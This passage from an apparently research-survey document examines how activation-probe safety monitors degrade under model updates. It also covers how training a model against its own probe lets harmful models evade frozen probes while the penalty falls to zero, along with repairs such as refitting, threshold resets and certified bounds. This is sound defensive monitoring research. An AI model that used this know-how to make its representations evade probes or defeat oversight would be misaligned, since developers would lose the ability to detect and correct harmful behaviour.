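When a frozen probe fails after an update, the information it used may still be in the activations but encoded differently, in which case a refit probe recovers it. If the change was a pure rotation, the refit probe can match every old score and radius. Tsatsos also trained new probes on the successor models, and in all eight cases their AUROC was higher than the original probe's on the base model, by 0.003 to 0.052. It is hard to know when to refit, because the encoding may change without a visible change in the model's outputs.

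The update may instead have removed the information, in which case refitting doesn't help. A rotation can't do this, because multiplying by Qᵀ undoes it. But suppose an update deletes the component along w from every activation. Every score becomes 0, and the harmful prompt in the running example moves by exactly 3, the shortest distance to the boundary. A refit probe might still detect harm from the other 4,095 directions, so the old probe's failure doesn't show whether the update removed the information or only changed how it is represented. Training a model against its probe could in principle cause either.

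Even a failed refit doesn't prove that the information was removed. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts almost surely still have different activations after training, so some trace of the difference remains. In practice, "removed" means that no probe the developer can realistically train can read the information. A linear probe may fail where a non-linear one succeeds, and both may fail for lack of training examples.

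In the third case, nothing changes after the developer fits the probe. Earlier training shaped the representation, and the probe learned the wrong boundary from it. For example, the model might represent one kind of harmful request much as it represents harmless ones, and the labeled examples might not include that kind. The certificates are still valid and up to date. Refitting the probe on the same labels would repeat the mistake, and comparing activations before and after an update won't reveal it, because it was there before the update.

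Tsatsos found a milder version of this problem. When tested on a source not used in training, the base-model probes flagged 59–81% of toxic requests and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. But they also flagged harmless requests that sounded alarming, which suggests that they had partly learned to detect alarming language. The fault would not have shown up if the test had left out those requests.

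## Measurements across ordinary model updates

In 2026, several researchers applied frozen probes to models that had been compressed, fine-tuned or replaced by a newer release. Nobody in the experiments below was trying to defeat the probe, but the activations for the same prompts still moved, an effect known as representation drift. Some monitors were almost unaffected, while others became useless.

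### Compressed and fine-tuned models

Duan tested the widest range of updates. The linear probes read activations from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then applied each probe, with its weights unchanged, to twelve updated versions of its model. With six layers and five versions of each probe, this gave 2,520 combinations, or cells, excluding some for which no compressed model was available.

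Some of the updates were quantizations, which save memory by rounding each weight to fit in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. Quantization is meant to change the model's outputs as little as possible.

The others used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 16, B and A together have 131,072 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W. A developer can keep the product separate or merge it into W. QLoRA trains the same kind of adapter on a model already quantized to 4 bits.

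| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, by method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Separate and merged adapters broke almost exactly the same cells, so the damage came from the change in weights, not from how the model was served. The higher figure for QLoRA is harder to interpret because the LoRA rows average over adapters for general instructions, safety and privacy, while the QLoRA row has only a safety adapter. The 2,520 cells also provide less evidence than 2,520 independent measurements would, because all the fine-tuning rows come from four adapters on each of two models.

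How much the probes degraded depended on what they were trained to detect. Over all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests to refuse. One adapter was trained to remove personal information from text, which may help explain the 57%. But another was trained to refuse unsafe requests, and the refusal probe was still the most stable of the four, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe that monitors it.

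A small loss of AUROC can accompany a larger loss of recall at the strict thresholds that monitors need. The harmfulness probe's median AUROC loss was 0.024, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. The recall figure applies only if someone finds the threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate on the updated model.

### A stable ranking with a broken threshold

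In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) also froze the threshold. They set it so that a linear probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then ran the same prompts through a newer public release or a later training stage of the same model. They studied 16 updates and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for 18 cases in all.

The false-positive rate at least doubled for ten of the 18 probes, fell by more than half for one, and stayed between those limits for the other seven. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes would have counted as out of date under Duan's criteria, which use AUROC.

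Both can hold because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful prompts are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are 0 and 2. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts and 37% of harmful ones, and the AUROC is 0.92. An update that adds 1.3 to every score leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged, but the old threshold now flags 15% of harmless prompts and 83% of harmful ones. If the update subtracts 1.3 instead, the monitor raises almost no false alarms but catches only 5% of harmful prompts.

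The measured cases include both directions. In the table, a base model is one trained only to predict text, and a chat model is one its developer has trained further to follow instructions.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
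| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

(The multipliers average the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, so the first differs slightly from 15.12/1.01. The last row uses a different dataset from the others.)

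In the ten cases where false alarms at least doubled, the monitor also caught more harmful prompts. The case in the last row is more dangerous because the monitor lost half its detections and raised fewer alarms, which its owner might mistake for an improvement. A single case is little evidence of how often this happens.

A change in the spread of the scores can also change the false-positive rate. In the example, stretching every score by half raises the rate from 1% to 6%, again without changing the AUROC. Shire and Kim examined 120 combinations of update and layer where the rate had changed by a factor of more than 1.5. The shift in the mean alone reproduced the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 32 of them, and the shift and the change in spread together did so in 103.

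The change in the false-positive rate depends on the threshold as well as the update. The shift of 1.3 raises the rate about sevenfold when the threshold is set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, and about fifteenfold when it is set to flag 1%. Six of the 18 real cases crossed the twofold limits at the 5% target, compared with 11 at 1%. A small non-linear probe was no safer, since its false-positive rate at least doubled in seven of the nine cases where the researchers tried it.

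Moving from a base model to a chat model seems to matter most, but the study can't establish this. Eight of the ten rises came from the first group of nine cases, which all started from base models and had the chat models read raw text without their usual formatting. The second group was mostly updates from one chat model to another with the usual formatting, and three of its nine cases crossed a limit. The kind of update and the formatting changed together, so either could explain the difference. Still, the four training stages that followed supervised fine-tuning in two model families multiplied the false-positive rate by only 0.78 to 1.06. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found a similar pattern in OLMo-2-7B, where a probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off.

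*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a shift across a fixed threshold in a model trained against its own frozen probe, so such shifts aren't limited to updates made for other reasons.

### Large movements with small losses

Tsatsos studied reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled by fine-tuning on 800,000 examples written with the help of a stronger model. This is a much heavier intervention than a small adapter. It rotated the direction in the activations that runs from safe to unsafe prompts, but the frozen probes still ranked prompts in the training benchmark about as well as before. The same was true on 2,474 prompts from other sources, where AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053 across the distilled and chat models.

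The size of the turn in the harm direction was a poor predictor of how much a frozen probe would degrade. The turn alone would have left the probe with 82–86% of the separation between the two classes in the distilled models, but it kept 88–98%. Directions for 38 distinctions unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts, so the change wasn't specific to the model's representation of harm. Tsatsos excluded versions trained with reinforcement learning alone because their activations had hardly moved, with a cosine of at least 0.9998 between a prompt's old and new activations.

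These results look much better than Duan's, and some of the difference probably comes from the choice of layer. Duan gave six fixed layers equal weight, while Tsatsos selected layers where the probe worked well on the original model, as did Shire and Kim. Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by up to 0.106 away from the selected layer. The studies also used different models and fine-tuning data, and Duan's probes read only the last token, while the others averaged over several tokens or the whole text. No experiment has varied these choices one at a time.

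### Resetting the threshold

If the update preserved the ranking, the easiest repair is to set a new threshold. The developer runs stored harmless prompts through the updated model and picks the threshold that flags 1% of them. In the example where every score rose by 1.3, this moves the threshold from 2.33 to 3.63 and restores both the 1% false-positive rate and the 37% detection rate.

Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts in the first nine cases, without new labels, and the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. But the reset doesn't necessarily restore detection. After the Mistral update, the monitor caught 35.1% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 39.6% before the update, and on the second dataset it caught 62.6%, down from 71.3%. In the other cases, detection stayed close to its earlier level or improved.

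The stored prompts must resemble the harmless traffic the monitor will receive. The developer also needs the text of the prompts, because scores from the old model don't measure the new one.

The same prompts can show whether a reset is needed. Across the layers in the first group of updates, counting how many stored prompts crossed the old threshold identified 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the others. A rule based on AUROC identified only 2% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved. Comparing the overall geometry of the activations before and after the update was also unreliable. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a standard similarity measure stayed above 0.99 out of 1 at every layer tested, even though the false-positive rate tripled.

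### Realigning the activations

Realignment keeps the probe frozen and maps the new model's activations to approximate the old model's. The developer runs the same unlabeled texts through both models and records the old activation h and the new activation h′ for each text. A regression then fits a matrix A and a vector c so that Ah′ + c is as close as possible to h. The probe reads Ah′ + c.

Duan tried this on 216 cells, and it repaired all 111 that had degraded enough to need it. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70, which is a lenient standard, but the typical result was much better. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment returned them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted to randomly shuffled pairs made the probes worse, so the repair depended on matching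 each text with itself.

In a separate check on 42 cells, refit probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Both results suggest that the updates mostly changed how the models encoded the information rather than removing it.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports more severe drift, with probes falling to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all three training runs tested. The experiment appears to have used very small transformers, with eight layers and 256-dimensional activations, trained from scratch on 120,000 stories built from templates. Such models may still be changing quickly, so the speed of the decay is weak evidence of how fast probes would decay on a large model after light fine-tuning.

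An affine map, the combination of matrix and vector described above, restored the probes in all nine cases tested. Dingeto fitted it to about 7,000 pairs of activations. Some of the nine cases involved models trained from different random starts instead of later versions of the same model. Dingeto also compared restricted versions of the map in three cases, only one of which involved a later version of the same model. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Nearly full recovery also required stretching or mixing activations along 16 to 64 directions. The rotation proof therefore describes part of the drift, but a rotation cannot undo all of the changes in these models.

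Realignment also has a simple effect on certificates. For a linear probe,

w·(Ah′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + (w·c + b)

so the realigned probe is just another linear probe, with weights Aᵀw. The developer can compute these weights once and pay nothing extra at run time, but must compute new certified radii. Suppose an update halves the component of every activation along w. Realignment doubles it again, which returns the harmful prompt in the running example to a score of 6. But the weights now have length 4 instead of 2, so the certified radius is 1.5 instead of 3. The probe's accuracy is back to normal, but it tolerates only half as large a perturbation of the new activations.

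Realignment does not reliably fix the threshold either. Shire and Kim tested it on their 18 cases and on nine LoRA fine-tunes of their own. The false-positive rate stayed off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with a general linear map, and in 13 with a map restricted to rotations and reflections. AUROC was acceptable by Duan's criteria throughout. A developer who realigns a probe should therefore still check its false-positive rate.

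Sometimes the information itself becomes harder to read. In another experiment, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M so that a probe could tell which of 64 common words had recently appeared in the text, then continued training without that objective. Newly fitted probes had an average AUROC of 0.98–0.99 at the start, 0.83–0.85 after 250 steps and 0.79–0.81 after 2,000, almost as low as in a model without the extra training. Because the probes were refitted, outdated probe weights cannot explain the decline. Information that a model has learned only to satisfy an added objective may be unusually easy to lose.

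### Anchored probes

Another approach describes each activation by its relation to other activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) uses a few hundred example texts as anchors. For each new text, the probe takes as input a list of the angles between that text's activation and every anchor's activation. For example, with anchor activations at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation (1, 1) becomes (45°, 45°). The list has the same number of entries for every model, even if the activations don't. A global anchored probe first joins the activations from many layers into one long vector, while a local one uses a single layer.

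The rotations described earlier leave angles unchanged, so using angles protects against them, but only if the updated model recomputes the anchors.

Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models with LoRA or QLoRA on 256 or 512 examples about refusals. They then applied frozen probes that separated unsafe prompts from harmless ones that sound alarming. The table gives the range of average AUROC losses over the four kinds of update, with the anchors' original activations kept.

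| Model | Standard probe | Global anchored | Local anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080–0.098 | 0.033–0.042 | 0.040–0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048–0.081 | 0.001–0.012 | 0.065–0.130 |

Global anchored probes clearly did best, but protection from rotation can't be the reason. They compared new activations with old anchors, so rotating the model would have changed the angles between them. Recomputing the anchors often helped the local probes, but it didn't consistently help the global ones and made them worse in several settings. Some of the global probes' advantage may come from reading six layers at once, since the standard figures average over probes that each read one. A standard probe could also read more layers.

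The standard probes' losses are surprising because Duan's refusal probe, which was tested on the same model (Qwen2.5-7B) with prompts from the same benchmark, rarely degraded. A monitor that still works after one fine-tune may degrade after another on similar data.

Anchored probes can also work on a separately trained model, where an ordinary frozen probe is unlikely to work. In question-answering tests between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same length, standard probes performed at chance while anchored probes transferred well. On one dataset for detecting unsafe replies, moving an anchored probe to a different model lowered its average AUROC from 0.949 to 0.864, even when the researchers chose the most transferable source model. Transfer can also fail completely. A transferred probe for predicting whether a model would solve a mathematics problem scored 0.524 on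 GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.787.

A linear anchored probe can have a certificate too. A perturbation of length r turns an activation of length ‖h‖ by at most arcsin(r/‖h‖) if r is smaller than ‖h‖. For example, a perturbation of length 3 turns an activation of length 50 by at most about 3.4 degrees. The activation's angle to any fixed anchor changes by no more than arcsin(r/‖h‖), so the probe's score changes by at most that bound times the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

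### Drift in units of certified radius

None of these studies measured drift in units of certified radius, though it would be easy to do. If a linear probe has weights w and a prompt's old score was a distance |s| from the cut-off, an update that moves the prompt's activation from h to h′ produces a drift of ‖h′ − h‖ · ‖w‖ / |s| radii. If this value is below 1, the old certificate covers the update for that prompt.

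If a monitor's verdict on a prompt changed after an update, the prompt's activations must have moved by at least their certified radius. The published error rates therefore give a minimum share of prompts whose activations moved this far. When the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, the activations of at least 14% of the harmless prompts moved this far. In the Mistral update that cut detection from 73.8% to 36.5%, those of at least 37% of the harmful prompts did.

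An unchanged verdict doesn't show how far an activation has moved. The movements estimated earlier for Tsatsos's distilled models are 5 to 11 times the running example's radius of 3, although the ranking hardly suffered. The models trained with reinforcement learning alone are the one favourable case. If an activation of length 50 keeps its length, a cosine of 0.9998 corresponds to a movement of 1.0, a third of the radius, and the old certificate would still apply.

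Shire and Kim came closest to a direct measurement when they fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA. They divided each entry of the activation by its standard deviation, as their probe does, and found that the average harmless activation moved by 16 to 59. For comparison, a typical prompt in the probe's training data lies about 64 from the average prompt in these units, because a vector of 4,096 entries, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a typical length of √4,096. Shire and Kim didn't report the margins and weight lengths needed to convert these distances into radii.

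How far the activations moved was again a poor guide to harm. After 25 training steps on a general instruction dataset, the average activation had moved by 29, but only by about 0.04 along the probe's direction. After 25 steps on a safety dataset, it had moved by 51, and by about 2.1 along that direction. The second shift was less than twice as large but changed the average score more than 50 times as much. The share of harmful prompts flagged rose by 4 percentage points in the first model and 27 in the second. A norm ball extends equally in every direction, so one large enough to cover the harmless update would also cover many harmful ones.

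Measuring drift as a multiple of the certified radius would add little for the prompts in the sample. The developer has to run each prompt through the updated model to compute h′, and can then run the probe on h′ to get the new verdict. The measurement could be useful for prompts that nobody has run. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen prompts moved by more than its radius, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of prompts from the same source would do so. This statistical test doesn't cover prompts that an attacker selects. Counting changed verdicts among the same 3,000 prompts would support the same kind of conclusion without a certificate, and it would ignore movements that don't change the verdict.

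## Experiments that train a model against its probe

Ordinary updates to a model can change a probe's scores, but only as a side effect. A developer can also train on the score itself, for example by penalizing the model whenever the probe detects harmful content. This is meant to make the model behave better, but it can also stop the probe from working.

### Selecting for a lower score

A small change Δθ in the model's weights changes the score of a given text by about ∇s·Δθ, where the gradient ∇s lists how fast the score rises with each weight. In an ordinary update, Δθ has no particular relation to ∇s, so the score may rise, fall or barely move. Training against the probe sets Δθ = −η∇s, where η is a small positive step size. This changes the score by about −η‖∇s‖², so each step lowers the score unless the gradient is zero.

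A weight update can't move every activation freely, but training a model against its probe favours the possible movements that lower the probe's score. A certificate's worst case is movement directly against the probe's weight vector w, which is too pessimistic for most ordinary drift but much more realistic for this kind of training.

The probe's score can fall because the model writes less harmful text or because it represents the same harmful text differently, so a lower score doesn't show that the model's behaviour has improved.

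### Frozen and updated probes

In September 2026, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compared these outcomes in three open models. The first, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1, has no built-in moderation, and the second was a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its tendency to refuse removed. Both complied with most harmful requests. The third, Qwen3-14B, is a reasoning model that often contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt pressures it.

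For harmfulness, the researchers fitted probes at layer 19 to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. They then repeated the following steps up to 50 times.

1. The model answers eight harmful and eight harmless prompts.
2. The probe scores every token of the answers. A token with score z adds a penalty of max(0, 1 + z), so a score of 6 costs 7, and a score of −1 or lower costs nothing.
3. The optimizer adjusts a LoRA adapter to reduce the average penalty, together with a second penalty that keeps the model close to its original version.
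4. The probe stays frozen, continues training on the new activations, or starts again from scratch, depending on the experiment.

The second penalty is a KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. The researchers computed it on ordinary instructions to preserve the model's abilities. Because it constrains only the model's outputs, it can't provide the limit on activation changes that a certificate needs. A rotation of the residual stream, for example, changes every activation but leaves the KL divergence at zero.

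The researchers tried single linear probes and sets of 16 non-linear probes, where a set flags a token if any of its probes does. The table gives harmfulness scores on 40 requests they had not used for training or choosing when to stop. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 (most harmful).

| Model and probe | Before training | Frozen | Continuously updated | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
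| Mistral, one linear | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, 16 non-linear | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, one linear | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, 16 non-linear | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero while the models remained harmful. The probe's average score dropped on both harmful and harmless answers, until the average harmful answer was on the harmless side of the fixed threshold. Updating the probe prevented this shift from eliminating the penalty, and the models' behaviour then changed.

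The models lost a modest amount of general ability. The researchers chose the least harmful version of each model that kept at least 95% of its original average on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. With an updated linear probe, most of the loss was in instruction following, where the score fell from 0.45 to 0.39 for Mistral and from 0.58 to 0.51 for Llama.

However, the penalty doesn't specify what a good answer looks like. In the chosen models trained with updated probes, at most 1% of answers were explicit refusals. Asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb" dish of chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text. The improvement was also fragile, since fine-tuning one of the Llama models on 400 harmless conversations raised its harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.83. Fine-tuning on the same data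 left the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 0.12. A developer would still need a working monitor after the next update.

In the honesty experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B against updated probes at 16 layers. They measured how often its answers under pressure were consistent with what it said when asked plainly. This share rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with linear probes, 0.70 with sets of non-linear probes and 0.75 with sets of linear probes. The answers stayed coherent. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers also used the 100 test prompts to choose the best version of each model.

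### Fresh probes still work

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes. For harmfulness, the best layer's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.90 across models and update methods, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For honesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. The models that had evaded a frozen probe still represented harmfulness in a form that a new linear probe could read.

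Most of this evidence comes from labeled texts that the trained model did not write. It shows that a probe can separate harmful from harmless text as the model reads it, which is easier to test than whether the probe would catch the model's own unusual answers. Fresh probes reached only 0.69 to 0.72 after training on the benchmark used to measure honesty, but they had reached only 0.73 before training.

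The updated and retrained probes' weight vectors turned by up to about 90 degrees from their starting directions. The model's representation of harm may not have turned as far, because fitting a probe finds a direction only imprecisely. In Wehner and Fritz (2025), *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, ten probes fitted to different samples from one unchanged model had an average cosine of 0.25, or about 76 degrees. The September experiments reused the same labeled examples, which should reduce this variation but may not remove it.

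### The original probe

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) repeated the harmfulness experiment with the same two base models and tested the original probe throughout. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether the probe used for training was frozen or updated. Updating the training probe can improve the model's behaviour without preserving the performance of a probe that a company has already deployed.

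Resetting the threshold couldn't repair this damage, because the probe's ranking of answers had deteriorated. After 400 updates, the original probe's AUROC on Mistral was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below harmless ones. Newly trained linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87.

How the probe's score enters training made a large difference. In the experiments described so far, the gradient passes through the probe into the activations it reads, so training can directly change how the model represents a text. Fel and colleagues also used the score only as a reward, which makes low-scoring answers more likely without sending a gradient through the probe. Under this training, the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. In one such run, the average difference between harmful and harmless activations rotated by about 50 degrees while the AUROC stayed at 0.84, so a large rotation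 doesn't by itself mean that a probe has failed.

A second task gave similar results. Qwen3.5-9B learned to solve arithmetic puzzles while a probe penalized it for opening a forbidden file that contained the target number. All the versions that used a probe nearly eliminated this cheating. When training passed gradients through the probe, the original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on permitted actions and its accuracy on forbidden ones) fell from 0.98 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Without those gradients, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Refitting the probe restored its balanced accuracy to at least 0.97 in both cases.

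In the harmfulness experiment, the most effective reward also made the models decline 14–20% of safe requests, compared with 2–10% for training through the probe, and very long training produced moralizing or repetitive answers. The harmfulness results come from one run per setting. They also concern ranking, and Shire and Kim's measurements showed that AUROC can stay stable even when the threshold is badly misplaced.

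### Toxicity in a smaller model

Wehner and Fritz found in October 2025 that the outcome of training a model against its probe depends on the training method. They prompted Gemma-3-1B, a model without safety training, to respond to toxic online comments.

One method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The model wrote five replies to each comment, and the researchers used a probe to choose the least toxic reply as the preferred answer and the most toxic as the rejected one. For comparison, they also made these choices with a separate text classifier. The other method was supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments, which normally makes a model more toxic. The researchers added a frozen probe's score to the loss, so the gradient passed through the probe.

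| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC of original probes | AUROC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | not applicable | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22–23% of the replies were toxic. DPO reduced this share, and the original probes remained accurate. In supervised fine-tuning, the probe penalty barely reduced toxicity and slightly lowered the original probes' AUROC, while newly trained probes performed well.

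Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO rewards the model for keeping the features that separate preferred from rejected answers. A simpler explanation is that the probe only labels the answers in DPO, so no gradient passes through it. This would fit the later findings of Fel and colleagues. Neither explanation accounts for the classifier run, where no gradient passed through a probe but fresh probes reached only 0.770. The differences may also be partly noise. Each toxicity rate comes from 100 replies in a single training run, so the supervised penalty's apparent benefit is a difference of three replies.

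### What happens to the certificate

In the running example, a harmful text scores 6 and has a certified radius of 3. Suppose a developer trains the model against this frozen probe until the penalty on the text reaches zero. The score must then be −1 or lower, so it has fallen by at least 7. Since ‖w‖ = 2, the activation has moved by at least 3.5.

The old certificate is still correct, because the probe still flags every point within 3 of the old activation. But the model no longer produces an activation in that region for this text. If the new score is exactly −1, the probe has a certified radius of 0.5 at the new activation, which guarantees that it flags no point within that radius. Further training could enlarge this radius.

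The same holds for any flagged text and any frozen probe used with this penalty. A larger certified radius only means the activation has to move further before the penalty reaches zero, which may take more training.

Refitting produces a new probe w′, whose certified radii are also easy to compute. If w′ is at 90 degrees to w, it reads a direction that the old probe ignored, so the old radii don't predict the new ones. A developer who refits after each update can have a valid set of certificates every time, but none of them limits what the next update will do.

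One way to keep the old certificates relevant is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the trained model's text. Some of the rewards in Fel and colleagues' experiments came from such a copy. The copy's weights never change, so a given text always produces the same activation in it, and the probe keeps the same certified radius there. But this turns the activation monitor into a text monitor. It requires running a second full model, and it can't detect anything that the trained model represents internally but that doesn't appear in its text.

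### Whether to train against probes at all

Many safety researchers oppose training a model against its probe. Byrnes's essay *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes two of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts favours both aligned thoughts and unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the Most Forbidden Technique", because developers need those tools to find out when a model is misbehaving.

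Byrnes agrees with both about straightforward training of language models. He makes an exception for a detector so reliable that no problematic thoughts would go undetected, which he considers unlikely. He also defends research on systems that store beliefs and desires separately, where a reward based on the beliefs would directly change only the desires. Language models have no such separation. Using a probe only as a reward removes the direct gradient through the probe, but the reward still changes weights that help produce the activations.

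Others see these tools as a way to build better models. Goodfire, the company behind Fel and colleagues' work, has a commercial interest in this approach because it wants to use interpretability to shape what a model learns from each training example. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organization FAR.AI, argues that detectors that stay reliable under adversarial pressure could help produce aligned models as well as identify misaligned ones.

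On an optimistic reading of the experiments, monitoring still works if the probe is refitted after training. Fresh linear probes worked after training against frozen probes, after training against probes updated dozens of times, and after a run of 400 updates. A plausible reason is that a model has to recognize a harmful request to refuse it, as Fel and colleagues point out, so improving its behaviour may require keeping the information that a probe reads. If so, a developer with labeled examples could train against one probe and monitor with another fitted afterwards.

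The more cautious reading is that these models did not themselves aim to avoid being read by probes. The training lowered the scores of particular probes, and nothing rewarded a model for defeating a probe fitted later. In other work, researchers have trained models whose activations evade a monitor. Repeatedly refitting the probe might also make a model's representations harder for any probe to read. The September experiments showed a small sign of this, as some later layers became harder to read when the researchers retrained the probe from scratch after every update.

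Refitting also requires the right labels. People can label toxic replies and bomb-making instructions by reading them. If a model had a hidden goal that it had not yet acted on, nobody would know which texts to label, and a good AUROC on known harms would be little reassurance.

Both readings support keeping some probes out of training and checking them after each update. Keeping them out takes care, because developers can train against a signal by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes this happening with models' written reasoning. A held-out probe may also degrade along with the one used in training. Fel and colleagues applied their penalty only at layer 19, but found that the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward.

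## Guarantees that cover the training process

A certificate for a frozen probe holds only if an activation moves less than a set distance, but training changes the weights that compute the activation. A proof that covers training could show that if the weights change by less than some amount, the activation stays within that distance.

### From weight changes to activation changes

Take a single layer that computes h = Wx from an input x. Training replaces W with W + ΔW, so the activation moves by ΔWx. The spectral norm s of ΔW limits the size of this movement:

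‖ΔWx‖ ≤ s‖x‖

The harmful prompt in the running example has a certified radius of 3. If ‖x‖ = 50, the verdict cannot change while s is below 3/50 = 0.06, whatever data or objective produced the weight change. A small rotation is also a weight change. If W starts as the identity matrix, replacing it with the 3.4-degree rotation that earlier brought the score to 0 changes W by 0.06 in spectral norm, which is right at the limit.

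An allowance of 0.06 can be very small for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. If every entry changes by 0.000015 and the signs line up in the worst way, the spectral norm of the change reaches 0.06. With random signs, each entry could change by about 0.0005 before the norm reached 0.06. Adam, a common optimizer, typically moves each weight by about the learning rate per step, so with a learning rate of 0.00001, two steps could use up the allowance in the worst case.

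The limit on s shrinks further when the probe reads a later layer. Suppose ten more layers lie between W and the probe, and each can amplify a difference in its input by a factor of up to 1.5. The movement can then grow by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so s must stay below 0.06/58, which is about 0.001. Training usually changes every layer. If all eleven layers change by the same s, each layer's input has length 50, and the changed layers still amplify by at most 1.5, the limit falls to about 0.00035. These figures are optimistic because the standard attention layer has no finite global Lipschitz constant.

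A developer can't use the bound to predict how large a change training will make. They could measure s after an update, but by then running the probe on the new model is easier. To get a guarantee in advance, they would have to work out which weights training could reach, or keep the weights inside a region that a proof already covers.

### Which weights training could reach

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, study data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training examples. Their method, abstract gradient training, computes a set that contains every possible result of a training run when an adversary can alter up to n examples in each batch.

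1. Give every weight an interval, with both ends at the weight's starting value.
2. Take the next batch. Use interval bound propagation or CROWN to bound the network's outputs for all weights inside the intervals.
3. Carry the bounds backwards through the network to find the lowest and highest gradient that each example could produce for each weight. Do this once for the example as it stands and once allowing for tampering.
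4. For each weight, assume that the adversary alters the n examples where tampering raises the gradient most. Average over the batch to get the highest possible gradient, and find the lowest in the same way.
5. Multiply both by the learning rate. Subtract the highest from the lower end of the weight's interval and the lowest from the upper end.
6. Repeat for every batch. The final intervals contain all the weights that training could produce from any permitted version of the data.

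Any property that holds for all weights in the final intervals also holds for the trained model. In principle, the property could be that a frozen probe still flags a particular text.

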